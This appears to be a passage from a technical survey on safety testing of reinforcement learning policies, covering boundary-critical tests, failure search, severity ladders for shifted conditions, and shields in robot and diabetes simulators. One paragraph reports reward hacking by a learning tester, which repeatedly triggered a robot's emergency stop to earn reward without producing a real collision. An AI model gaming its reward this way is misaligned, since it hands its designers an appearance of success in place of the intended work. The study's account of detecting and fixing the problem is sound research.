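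Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing, in simulated encounters between two and three aircraft. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. This second search is more useful for building boundary-critical tests, because a failure was probably avoidable if another system avoided it in the same encounter.

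*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that a deep reinforcement learning tester discovered more likely failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. But in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that a tester rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to produce only those and never find a failure. Researchers often add a heuristic to prevent this, such as a reward for bringing a car close to a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm, which found failures at a simulated pedestrian crossing without the heuristic, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

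Adaptive stress testing produces a whole sequence of events that ends in failure. To turn this into a boundary-critical test, the tester replays the sequence, calculates the margin at each step, and hands control to the policy while the margin is small but not yet negative. Searching for near misses from the outset can also help. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) includes them among the events a search for driving failures might target.

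#### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues searched over starting conditions instead of disturbances. Good agents seldom fail, which made failures hard to find. The typical humanoid agent in their study fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for about 300,000. A random test as long as training would still have had more than a 5% chance of missing every fall, and a program learning what causes falls would have had almost no examples.

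They got around this by using earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. They trained a predictor on data they had already collected to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. The median search found a failure after 5 episodes in driving and 33 with the humanoid. Random testing needed 198 and 3,100 times as many, respectively. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

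The shortcut depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. If training removes one kind of failure and introduces another, the predictor will probably assign high risk to the wrong starts. A high predicted risk also doesn't establish that the margin is small, since the agent could be likely to fail from that start because of a strange gap in its skills. To use the results as boundary-critical tests, the tester has to calculate the margin of each start and keep only the starts with small margins.

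#### Delta

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a method that combines a search for failures with a comparison between two agents. It begins with CureFuzz, an existing program that makes small random changes to starting states and uses a novelty measure to steer the search towards unfamiliar situations. The researchers ran CureFuzz for two hours at a time on five standard control tasks. It found many failures even in agents that succeeded in almost every ordinary episode. For instance, the one-legged Hopper robot succeeded in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes, but CureFuzz found an average of 154 failures for it.

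In Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, a failure means falling or exceeding a joint limit. In MountainCar it means taking more than 200 steps to reach the top of a hill, and in Acrobot it means scoring below −100. Failure counts from these last two tasks are better read as measures of poor performance than of safety.

Delta's own contribution is its second stage. It trains a challenger agent on the logs from the first stage, without further practice in the simulator, and then looks for starting states from which the challenger earns more reward than the original agent. It found about 2,500 of these per task on average. They aren't boundary-critical tests, because a lower reward is not a safety violation. Comparing the agents on safety cost instead would be valuable, because if the challenger avoids harm from a start where the original agent does not, harm is avoidable from that start. According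 to He and colleagues, a team can add other concerns to the reward and rerun the method, though their experiments don't test a safety cost.

### A tester that cheats and repeats itself

A learning tester can go wrong in the same ways as any other learning agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated factory worker to walk into the path of a mobile robot. The robot ran a conventional controller that predicted the worker's movements, so the study is about the tester, not a learned policy. Huck and colleagues ignored collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since the robot wasn't at fault.

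Huck and colleagues first rewarded the worker for risk, added up over time. The worker earned a little for each step spent close to the moving robot and much more for a collision. It often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, walk away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. This earned plenty of reward without causing a collision. Such behavior is called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. Ending these runs early reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Huck and colleagues then rewarded only the single riskiest moment of each run. They saw no further reward hacking, and average running times fell by 19% to 61%.

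The second problem was that the learning tester tended to repeat the same types of collision. With the improved reward, it caused more collisions than a random tester in 24 of 27 comparisons. But when Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types, by features such as direction and speed, the advantage mostly disappeared. Across nine combinations of starting position and scanner setting, the learning tester found more types than the random one in four, fewer in one and the same number in the other four. A thousand collisions of one type are useful for confirming a fault, but they make a poor test set. Keeping every failure the search finds weights the results towards the failures that were easiest to find. Grouping similar failures and keeping a limited number from each group removes most of this bias.

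### Starts that the policy would never reach

A developer whose policy fails boundary-critical tests can reply that the policy would never have got into those situations. This is sometimes true, as with the late-braking policy when it starts at 26 metres and 20 m/s. Its crash from there doesn't show that it would crash on an ordinary trip.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because other things can put a policy in a state it wouldn't reach on its own. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels from its usual braking point, 33.3 metres away, to the 26-metre mark in 0.37 seconds. A camera dropout of less than half a second or a slightly late handover from a human driver would be enough. Still, the tester should show that a start is reachable and find out whether the policy fails because the margin is small or because the state is unfamiliar. Three methods address this, and each has gaps.

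**Replaying an action prefix** means starting from an ordinary state and forcing a sequence of actions before the policy takes over, as Tappler and colleagues do. For the vehicle, the tester could start 60 metres away at 20 m/s, coast for 1.7 seconds and hand over at 26 metres. This avoids physically impossible states and proves that the environment allows the situation, but not that the tested policy would take those actions. If the policy has a memory, the tester should also feed it the observations from the prefix, since it could otherwise fail only because it lacks them. In a random environment, the same prefix can lead to different states, so the tester must recalculate the margin at each handover.

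**Starting from the policy's own trajectories** fully answers the developer's reply. The tester runs the policy many times and saves the states in which the margin was small. However, a careful policy produces few such states, and they can be unrepresentative. Under the late-braking policy at 20 m/s, only vehicles with brakes weaker than about 6.4 m/s² come within 2 metres of the boundary, so the tests would not cover vehicles with stronger brakes. Uesato and colleagues also avoid unreachable starts, by drawing only from the training distribution. For the braking vehicle, that would rule out every start with less than 6.7 metres to spare.

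Adding equally novel starts with wide margins separates the effect of a small margin from the effect of an unfamiliar state, although it does not prove reachability. Under the late-braking policy, vehicles pass the 26-metre mark at speeds between 10 and about 17.7 m/s. Starts there at 20 m/s and 7.7 m/s are both 2.3 m/s outside that range, so they are roughly equally unusual, but the slower start has 22 metres to spare when braking at 8 m/s². If a policy crashes in 40% of the tight starts and 35% of these wide-margin controls, its main problem is probably unfamiliarity. If it crashes in only 1% of the controls, the small margin is the better explanation.

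A difference in speed is a crude measure of novelty, and matching is harder when the policy sees camera images. One possible approach is the novelty measure in Delta, which trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on the states visited so far. The copy is less accurate further from those states, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a new state is. A tester could train such a network on the policy's training states and choose controls whose errors match those of the tight starts. Delta does not use the measure for this purpose, and a state that is novel to this network may not be novel to the policy.

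For most purposes, action prefixes with matched controls are the best main test because they can cover all the margins and contexts of interest. Results for starts from the policy's own trajectories are worth reporting separately because failures there do not depend on an unusual event.

### Conditional failure rates and fair comparisons

The failure rate on boundary-critical tests is conditional on being near the boundary, in the mix of situations the tester chose, so a policy that fails 38% of them does not have a 38% chance of causing harm in use. If such situations arose in one trip out of 10,000, the policy would cause harm in about one trip out of 26,000. If the policy got into them on every trip, it would cause harm in 38% of trips. Estimating the overall risk requires separate information about how often these situations arise, which the test doesn't provide.

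Results from a search for failures need even more care. The search kept only the cases in which the policy failed, so the failure rate on those cases is close to 100% by construction. The number of failures found in two hours is not a rate either, because it depends on the speed of the computer and on how the search avoids duplicates. It also depends on how the robot fails, since a robot that falls over quickly finishes its episodes sooner, which leaves time for more tests.

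Tests found by attacking one policy are also unfair for comparing it with another. He and colleagues provide a good illustration, although they present the results as evidence of successful repair. They retrained their agents on episodes in which the challenger had done better, then tested the improved agents on the old failures. They also ran a fresh two-hour search against each improved agent. The figures are averages over five runs:

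| Task | Failures found in the original agent | Old failures that remained after retraining | Failures found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

The Walker2D agent's failures appear to have fallen by 98% when measured on the old tests, but by 58% when measured with the new search. For Hopper, the two figures are 74% and 31%. The agents did improve, but the old tests greatly overstate the improvement because the original search picked them for the original agent's weaknesses.

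To compare policies fairly, a tester can use starts that don't depend on any of them, such as starts sampled at chosen margins or found by a search for a solution. The tester can also attack every policy with the same method and the same amount of computing time, then run each policy on the tests that the others failed. If policy A fails 20% of the tests that B failed, while B fails 70% of the tests that A failed, that is reasonable evidence that A handles these situations better. The tester should leave each policy's own failures out of its score, and will need new tests if any are used for retraining.

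## Shifted tests that change layout, sensing or dynamics

How a developer should respond to a failed shifted test depends on what changed and whether the policy could detect it. A vehicle that can detect that its brakes are weak should brake earlier. If it can't, it can stay safe only by always driving as though they might be weak, and adding a sensor may be better than more training.

### What changed, and whether the policy could notice

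Besides the changes in the taxonomy by Wibowo and colleagues, safety tests need to cover changes to the limit on harm and to the length of the episode, which are easy to overlook. For the braking vehicle, the main kinds of shift are:

| What changes | Example | Could the policy notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state or layout | Obstacle at 100 m, after training on 40 to 80 m | Usually at once, if its sensors show the layout |
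| Observations | Distance reading 4 m too long | Sometimes |
| Dynamics | Brakes of 4 m/s² | Only by acting and observing the result |
| Constraint or budget | A required gap of 5 m to the obstacle | Only if it receives the new limit or learns from costs |
| Episode length | Ten obstacles in a row instead of one | Rarely, before the usual end has passed |

Some sensor faults are much easier to detect than others. If the distance reading is 10% too high, then at 20 m/s it falls by 2.2 metres every tenth of a second. The speedometer implies a fall of 2 metres, so a policy that compares the two could detect the fault. If the reading is always 4 metres too high, it falls at the right rate, and the policy can't detect the error from these inputs.

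A policy can't detect weak brakes until it uses them. Half a second of braking slows the vehicle by 2 m/s if $a$ is 4 m/s², compared with 3 to 4 m/s for the brakes in training. A policy with memory could therefore test the brakes while it still has plenty of room and adjust, but one that reacts only to its current speed and distance can't.

The definition of harm should stay fixed, but a test can reasonably change the limit if the policy receives the new limit as an input or can learn it from costs. Otherwise, a violation shows only that the policy lacked information about the new limit.

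A policy can fail a test with longer episodes even if its behaviour hasn't changed. A 1% chance of harm per day becomes about 6.8% over a week, and the same daily cost adds up to seven times as much against a fixed budget. The tester has to scale the budget or report harm per unit of time before concluding that the policy got worse. In Kwon and colleagues' diabetes simulator, the policy observes the time of day and counts of meals and insulin doses that reset at midnight, so it can't directly tell day six from day one.

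### Building a ladder of severities

A severity ladder is a series of values of one coordinate, such as road friction, at which the tester runs the same tests. It can show how slippery the road has to be before the policy fails, which a single wet-road test can't.

The ladder should start inside the training range, to include a result under familiar conditions, and then move outwards in regular steps. Steps in physical units are easier to interpret than labels such as "mild" and "severe". Each step should use the same random seeds and, where possible, the same safety margins, because a shift can move the boundary. Some coordinates need steps in both directions. For example, a patient who is more sensitive to insulin than the training patient risks low glucose, while one who is less sensitive risks high glucose. Once the results show roughly where failures begin, extra steps in that interval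 can locate the point more precisely.

Take the late-braking policy, which brakes at $v^2/12$ metres from the obstacle, and a second policy that brakes 5 metres earlier. The speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 20 m/s, and the obstacle starts 60 to 80 metres away, so that even the weakest brakes leave enough room to stop:

| Braking (m/s²) | Collisions, late-braking policy | Collisions, braking 5 m earlier |
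|---|---|---|
| 6 (edge of training) | 0% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 27% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 90% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 100% |

The late-braking policy has no safety margin beyond its training range. The other policy begins to collide when braking falls below about 5.2 m/s², and its fastest vehicles collide first because they need the most extra distance. Impact speed is worth recording too, because collisions can become more severe even after every test ends in one. From 20 m/s, the late-braking policy hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s when braking at 5.5 m/s² and at 12.9 m/s when braking at 3.5 m/s².

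A single "out-of-distribution" score would hide most of this, and averaging over several kinds of shift would hide even more. A tester who used only brakes of 5 and 5.5 would report that the earlier-braking policy collides in 13% of shifted tests, while one who used 3.5 and 4 would report 95% for the same policy. Neither would learn where the policy stops being safe.

### Obstacles that move from the centre to the edges

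In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues define a layout shift with a formula, which makes it possible to calculate how large the shift is. Their agents keep the same network after training but receive a record of earlier steps and episodes on the current task, including the rewards and costs. They can use this record to adapt. (Researchers in this area call the record the "context", a word that here means the parameters of the environment.)

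The simplest task, SafeDarkRoom, is a grid in which the agent can see only its own position. One version has 9 by 9 cells and 25 obstacles. The agent starts at the centre, earns reward for reaching a hidden goal and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle. SafeDarkMujoco is a similar task for simulated robots that move continuously and have no sensors for detecting objects at a distance.

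During training, obstacles and goals cluster near the centre, and during testing they cluster near the edges. Write $d(x)$ for the distance of cell $x$ from the centre, with $\alpha > 0$ controlling how tightly they cluster. For one obstacle, the two distributions are

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(x)}}{Z_-}, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha d(x)}}{Z_+},$$

where $Z_-$ and $Z_+$ make the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one by the other gives

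$$\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} = \frac{Z_-}{Z_+}\, e^{2\alpha d(x)} .$$

The ratio of testing to training probability grows exponentially with distance from the centre, at twice the rate at which either distribution changes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ on the 9-by-9 grid, an obstacle is about 30 times less likely to land on the centre cell in testing than in training, and almost ten times more likely to land on any given corner. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.49.

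#### Is this extrapolation?

Moeini and colleagues designed this shift because earlier tests held out randomly placed goals, which an agent can probably reach by interpolating between nearby training goals. Moving the goals and obstacles outwards is meant to require extrapolation. They support this by proving that the total variation distance between the two distributions approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

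That limit has little bearing on any benchmark that could be built. For any finite $\alpha$, both distributions give every cell a positive probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and independent draws for the 25 obstacles, about 8% of training layouts have an obstacle in any given corner, so an agent that trains on thousands of layouts will meet obstacles in every corner many times. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, the training goal ends up on the centre cell, where the agent already is, and there is little to learn.

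Under the same assumptions, a typical whole test layout is tens of millions of times more likely under the test distribution than under the training distribution. The agent has met obstacles in all these places before, but almost never so many near the edges at once. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a new combination of familiar values than to extrapolation. It is still a demanding test, especially for an agent that has learned to expect danger near its starting point.

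The formula also provides a natural ladder, although the benchmark uses only its two ends. Replace the exponent with $\beta d(x)$ and move $\beta$ from $-0.5$ to $0.5$:

| $\beta$ | Average distance from centre (cells) | Total variation distance from training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (training) | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0 (uniform) | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 (reversed) | 4.1 | 0.49 |

The goals also move outwards, so the average distance to the goal grows by about 60%. The agent has to travel further but starts with fewer obstacles around it. A change in cost therefore reflects both the unfamiliar layout and the different task, and separating the two effects requires the best achievable scores as a reference.

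#### Safety while the agent is still learning the layout

Moeini and colleagues compared their training method, SCARED, with several alternatives. On the shifted layouts, SCARED's cost per episode fell and its reward rose as the record of earlier episodes grew. Safe AD, which trains a network to imitate the logged learning histories of other safe algorithms, also improved in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly. In SafeDarkMujoco, Safe AD's reward rose but its cost did not fall.

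*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reuses these tasks, with 100 test tasks for each. It gives SCARED a shield that predicts the future cost of each candidate action and makes an action less likely if its predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. In SafeDarkRoom, the shield reduced the average cost per episode from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90.

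In SafeDarkMujoco, the shielded robots initially incurred higher costs than the unshielded ones. Their costs became lower from the second episode for one robot type and the third for the other, and were 20% and 25% lower, respectively, over the remaining episodes. An average over all episodes would hide the early increase, which matters if the first episode takes place on a real robot. Some early cost is hard to avoid because an agent that can't see obstacles has to locate them by running into them.

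The two studies also define success differently. Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within the budget in every episode, while the Q-barrier study requires this only of the average over all episodes. Suppose the budget is 5 and a policy's expected cost is 30 in the first episode and 2 in each of the next nine. The average is 4.8, so the policy meets the Q-barrier study's requirement, but it fails the stricter one because its expected cost in the first episode is six times the budget.

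### Unseen speeds and a sweep of budgets

Both studies also use SafeVelocity, in which a simulated two-legged or four-legged robot has a target speed that varies between tasks. Both class the held-out speeds as unseen but in-distribution. Moeini and colleagues used speeds from 0.5 to 1.0 times a standard speed, in steps of 0.05. If they held out 0.75, for example, the agent could still train on 0.70 and 0.80. The Q-barrier study used a range of 0.5 to 2.0, which is three times as wide, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

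Safe AD handled the new layouts in SafeDarkRoom fairly well but failed on the unseen speeds, although Moeini and colleagues describe the speed tests as more straightforward than the layout shift. With the four-legged robot, Safe AD's cost rose and its reward fell as it gained experience.

In these tests, the shield reduced the four-legged robot's average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised its average reward from 248 to 324. For the two-legged robot, average cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but average reward also fell, from 253 to 154. The study suggests that the shield became too cautious there because its predictions were least accurate for that robot.

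#### Changing the budget

These agents receive the cost budget as an input, so a tester can change the budget and check whether they respond. Moeini and colleagues tried 100 budgets for each task, from 1 to 10 in SafeDarkRoom, 10 to 50 in SafeDarkMujoco and 0 to 5 in SafeVelocity. SCARED earned more reward as the budget rose, and its highest episode cost stayed close to the budget. The methods that update the network during testing behaved much the same at every budget.

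The Q-barrier study ran a similar sweep. With the shield, the average cost per episode exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero, where a small error in the predicted cost is enough to cause a violation. The shielded agent also earned the most reward in every environment except the two-legged robot, one of five tested. For that robot, one competing method had an average cost of around 6 when the budget was 1.

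The sweep varies severity in steps, but it doesn't test extrapolation because training also used a variety of budgets. The measures also differ in strictness, since keeping the highest-cost episode within the budget is harder than keeping the average cost within it.

### Checking that a sensing shift reached the system

A change to a camera image may not affect the system under test, because the network might ignore the part of the picture that changed. A pass would then be no evidence that the network can handle new images. *SEVI*, the robot safety study by Shithil and Liu, includes a check for this.

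In Shithil and Liu's hardware task, a robot arm inserts a USB connector into a slot on a motherboard. A safety critic predicts the risk of each proposed action. If the predicted risk or the critic's uncertainty is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. For the shifted tests, Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables and the area around the slot.

They then measured how far the critic's internal features had moved. With $z$ for the features of one observation and action, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the average and covariance of those features under normal conditions, the Mahalanobis distance is

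$$M = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)} .$$

The metric measures how far the critic's features are from their average, relative to how much they normally vary. This distance averaged about 1.2 under normal conditions and exceeded 8.5 with the new objects and cables, so the change clearly showed in those features.

These distances can be compared only with each other. The average of $M^2$ over the data used to calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ should be about $k$, the number of features. The critic's last hidden layer has 256 units, so an average distance of 1.2 suggests that the calculation involved extra scaling or far fewer features. A distance of 8.5 in another system could therefore mean something quite different.

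The distance measures how novel a shift is, not how dangerous it is. A small distance doesn't show that a shift is harmless, because the critic may be unable to detect the shift. For instance, the constant 4-metre error in the vehicle's distance reading would produce ordinary features. It is safer to treat a large distance only as evidence that the test changed something the network responds to.

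#### What the shift did to the safety critic

Shithil and Liu measure their critic's accuracy as the average of two rates: the share of unsafe runs that it flags and the share of safe runs that it does not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the USB task, the critic's score fell from 0.84 under normal conditions to 0.74 under the shift. The score of a simpler critic that estimates only risk fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

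The loss of safety is much larger than the fall of 0.10 suggests. The share of unsafe runs that the *SEVI* critic missed rose from 18% to 43%, while the share of safe runs it wrongly flagged fell from 14% to 9%. The rise in missed unsafe runs matters more than the drop in false alarms for a system meant to prevent damage.

In one of the simulated tasks, the robot pulls the middle block from a stack of three. The critic's score fell from 0.93 to 0.80 on the shifted set, which mixes new camera views with near-boundary stacks, so the drop could come from either change or both. The published feature distances cover only the USB task, so they don't help explain this drop. Tests that moved only the camera, by perhaps 5, 10 and 20 degrees, would have shown how much of the drop was due to sensing.

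These figures describe only the critic, because Shithil and Liu tested it under shift separately from task learning. They also report that *SEVI* averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour training session on the real robot, compared with 35 for a recovery system that used the simpler critic. This is good evidence that *SEVI* makes training safer, but it doesn't show how safe the finished policy would be among unfamiliar cables.

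### One simulated patient, then nine others

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues tests changed dynamics much more broadly. Its policies recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients. The policies observe glucose readings, recent insulin and food, and the meal schedule, but none of the physiological parameters that determine how a patient responds.

Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, for children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine combinations, they trained every algorithm on a single patient and tested it on nine others in the same age group. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also calculated a risk index that gives extra weight to low glucose, which is more immediately dangerous than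 high glucose. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 → 5.9 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 → 5.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 → 6.2 |
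| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 → 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 → 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 → 20.0 |

CPO's drop amounts to about two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as example training targets. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient but missed both on the new patients.

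PCPO is the exception because its policies already did poorly on the training patient, keeping glucose in range barely a third of the time. They did about as badly on new patients, so ranking the algorithms by smallest drop would put PCPO first even though it performed worst.

The table reports clinical outcomes, not the cost the algorithms trained on. Kwon and colleagues report that the two are related, but the table doesn't show how often the policies exceeded their cost budget. The simulator rejects insulin doses when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, so the results describe the policies with that protection in place.

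#### Patients, episode length and difficulty

Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven. Kwon and colleagues note in an appendix that they report in-distribution performance over seven days, so the scores for the training patient and the new patients appear to come from episodes of the same length. If so, the drop is due to the change of patients, not the longer test. The effect of episode length remains unknown, and measuring it would require one-day scores for the same policies on both the training patient and the new ones.

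Some of the new patients may be harder for any policy to control. The main comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include the best achievable score for each patient. However, later results in the study show that a much higher score was possible for at least one group. CPO with a shield kept patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump in range 95.1% of the time.

One patient is also a very narrow base for training. Kwon and colleagues had a sensible reason for using only one, since patient data are scarce in practice, but it makes nearly any difference between people a shift. The ten simulated adults weigh between 63 and 111 kg and also differ in how they absorb food and respond to insulin. A policy trained on nine of them might handle the tenth much better. The study gives strong evidence that safety on one patient doesn't carry over to others, but it doesn't show how the gap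 changes with more training patients.

The patients differ in many parameters at once, so testing on them also doesn't provide a severity ladder. A tester could build one by taking the training patient and changing only the response to insulin, in steps of perhaps 10% in each direction. That would show how large a change the policy tolerates before low glucose becomes common.

### Adding a shield that learns the patient's responses

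The new patients' physiology is hidden, but their earlier responses to food and insulin give some information about it. The policies in the study can make little use of this information because they receive only the current readings and a few summaries of recent events. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a shield with a model that adapts to each patient. The shield forecasts glucose for the next two hours under each candidate action and lowers the probability of actions with unsafe forecasts.

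The model combines several learned patterns of glucose change and adjusts their weights to match the patient's recent record. The braking vehicle could use the same idea. Suppose it has one model for brakes that decelerate it at 4 m/s² and another for brakes that decelerate it at 8 m/s². Half a second of braking should slow it by 2 m/s under the first model and 4 m/s under the second. If it slows by 3 m/s, an equal blend of the two fits best, which corresponds to a deceleration of 6 m/s².

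The shield usually helped, though by very different amounts:

| Patients | Average gain in time in range (points) | Range across algorithms | Algorithms with less stable glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 | −0.2 to 8.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Type 2, with pump | 7.8 | 2.0 to 14.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2, without pump | 4.4 | 0.7 to 11.8 | 3 of 8 |

The averages are calculated from the study's results for each algorithm. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues give an average gain of 6.08 points, which roughly matches the average for the six algorithms that improved but not the average for all eight. The gain of 11.8 points is also uncertain. Its reported variation across training runs is exactly zero, so it probably comes from a single run.

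Averaged over the three diabetes types, shielded CPO reached 86.9%, close to the 87.3% that unshielded CPO reached on the training patient, which suggests that the shield recovered most of what CPO had lost. The comparison is approximate because the unshielded scores implied by the shield results average about 79%, above the 76.7% in the main table.

#### Where the shield fell short

The shield could do little for PCPO, whose time in range stayed at or below about 45%. It considers only the insulin doses that the policy already rates highly, which doesn't help much if all of them are bad. A simpler shield based on fixed rules sometimes did better in these cases, but it often made things worse with most other policies. It gave large doses for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again.

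Even the predictive shield made glucose less stable in five of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. For three algorithms in patients without a pump, variability rose by 4 to 5 points while time in range improved slightly, so a tester who looked only at time in range would have missed the increase.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the shield's forecast is unlikely to overestimate glucose by more than a given error, an action that passes the check is equally unlikely to cause low glucose within the two hours. This safety guarantee assumes that the error bound holds for the patient in question, and it may not hold for a new patient. They acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could also invalidate the forecasts.

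The shield pauses its forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there led to repeated and unnecessary corrections. That band contains the clinical limit of 70, so the forecasts help the policy least near the boundary. Boundary-critical tests that start new patients in this band would be valuable. A replication should also confirm that the forecasting model never trained on the test patients, because such training would give the shield information that the policies lacked.

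### Hidden parameters and wider training ranges

A system that must infer a hidden parameter is most vulnerable before it has any evidence. The diabetes shield, for instance, relies on fixed rules until it has enough history to make forecasts. Evaluators should therefore report its violations in the first few hours separately from those later in the week. Moeini and colleagues cite an earlier shield by Kwon and others that adapts to unseen environments in a similar way and uses conformal prediction. This method sets error bounds from the size of past errors, so the bounds become less reliable as conditions move away from those in which the errors were measured.

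Tests should also change dynamics parameters, such as road friction, in the middle of an episode. A vehicle that tries its brakes on a dry road learns about that road's friction, but this evidence no longer applies when it drives onto ice. If it brakes safely when the road is icy from the start but crashes when the ice appears later, it can identify the surface but is too slow to revise its estimate.

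The main alternative to inference is to train the policy on a wider range of conditions so that it can work without identifying the current one. For the vehicle, this means including braking decelerations as low as 4 m/s² in training. At 20 m/s, a policy that can't measure its brakes would then have to start braking 50 metres from the obstacle, whereas the late-braking policy starts at 33.3 metres. The retrained policy would pass every step of the ladder down to 4 m/s² and collide at 3.5 m/s².

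This added safety reduces performance on good roads. With brakes of 8, the vehicle would now stop 25 metres short of the obstacle, compared with 8.3 metres before. A policy that can infer the state of its brakes could avoid most of that loss. Each step of the ladder should therefore record reward as well as violations. Kwon and colleagues point out that studies of wider or adversarial training mainly measure reward and leave safety largely unexamined.

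### How far a pass extends

A pass applies to the shifts and severities tested. We can reasonably assume it also holds between two tested values when the danger changes steadily with the shifted parameter. For example, if the vehicle stops safely with braking strengths of 5.5 and 6, it will also stop safely at 5.75. This assumption is unreliable for camera glare, because glare at one angle can blind a camera that works at the angles on either side.

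A policy that passes each ladder separately may also still fail when two changes occur together. At 20 m/s, the policy that brakes 5 metres earlier than the late-braking one has 5 metres in reserve. Brakes weakened to 5.5 m/s² use up 3 metres of that reserve, and a distance reading that is 4 metres too long uses up 4, so the policy stops in time with either fault alone. Both faults together use up 7 metres, and the policy hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s.

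## Telling an unsafe policy from an impossible test

A collision is evidence against a policy only if another policy could have avoided it. Generators of shifted and boundary-critical tests often produce situations where no policy could avoid a collision. Counting these as failures makes every policy look more dangerous than it is, by an amount that varies between test sets.

### How many braking tests are impossible?

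Suppose a tester keeps the training ranges for speed (10 to 20 m/s) and distance (40 to 80 metres) and only weakens the brakes. No policy can survive a start in which the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$. With brakes of 4 m/s², the stopping distance exceeds 40 metres only at speeds above $\sqrt{320}$, or about 17.9 m/s. At any speed above that, the share of obstacle distances that are too short is $(v^2/8 - 40)/40$. Averaging over all speeds gives

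$$P_{a=4} = \frac{1}{10}\int_{\sqrt{320}}^{20} \frac{v^2/8 - 40}{40}\, dv \approx 0.026,$$

so about 2.6% of the tests are impossible. With brakes of 3 m/s², the 8 becomes a 6, the lower limit drops to $\sqrt{240}$, or about 15.5 m/s, and the result is 14.4%. With the brakes used in training, it is zero.

Now take a policy that brakes as hard as it can in every test, but half a second late:

| Braking (m/s²) | All collisions | Unavoidable | Avoidable | Collisions as a share of survivable starts |
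|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.7% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 25.8% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 13.3% |

The collision rate rises by 16 points when the brakes weaken, but nearly 12 of those points come from impossible starts. Showing only the first column of the severity ladder would greatly overstate how quickly the policy deteriorates.

Impossible tests also make policies look more alike. With braking limited to 3 m/s², a policy that crashes in 2% of the survivable starts has an overall collision rate of 16.1%, and one that crashes in 4% of them has a rate of 17.8%. The second policy causes twice as many avoidable collisions, but its overall rate is only about a tenth higher.

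### Where impossible tests come from

Shifted tests usually become impossible because the tester changes one parameter without adjusting the starting states. A boundary-critical test can become impossible if a small error in the calculated margin puts a starting state outside the viable set.

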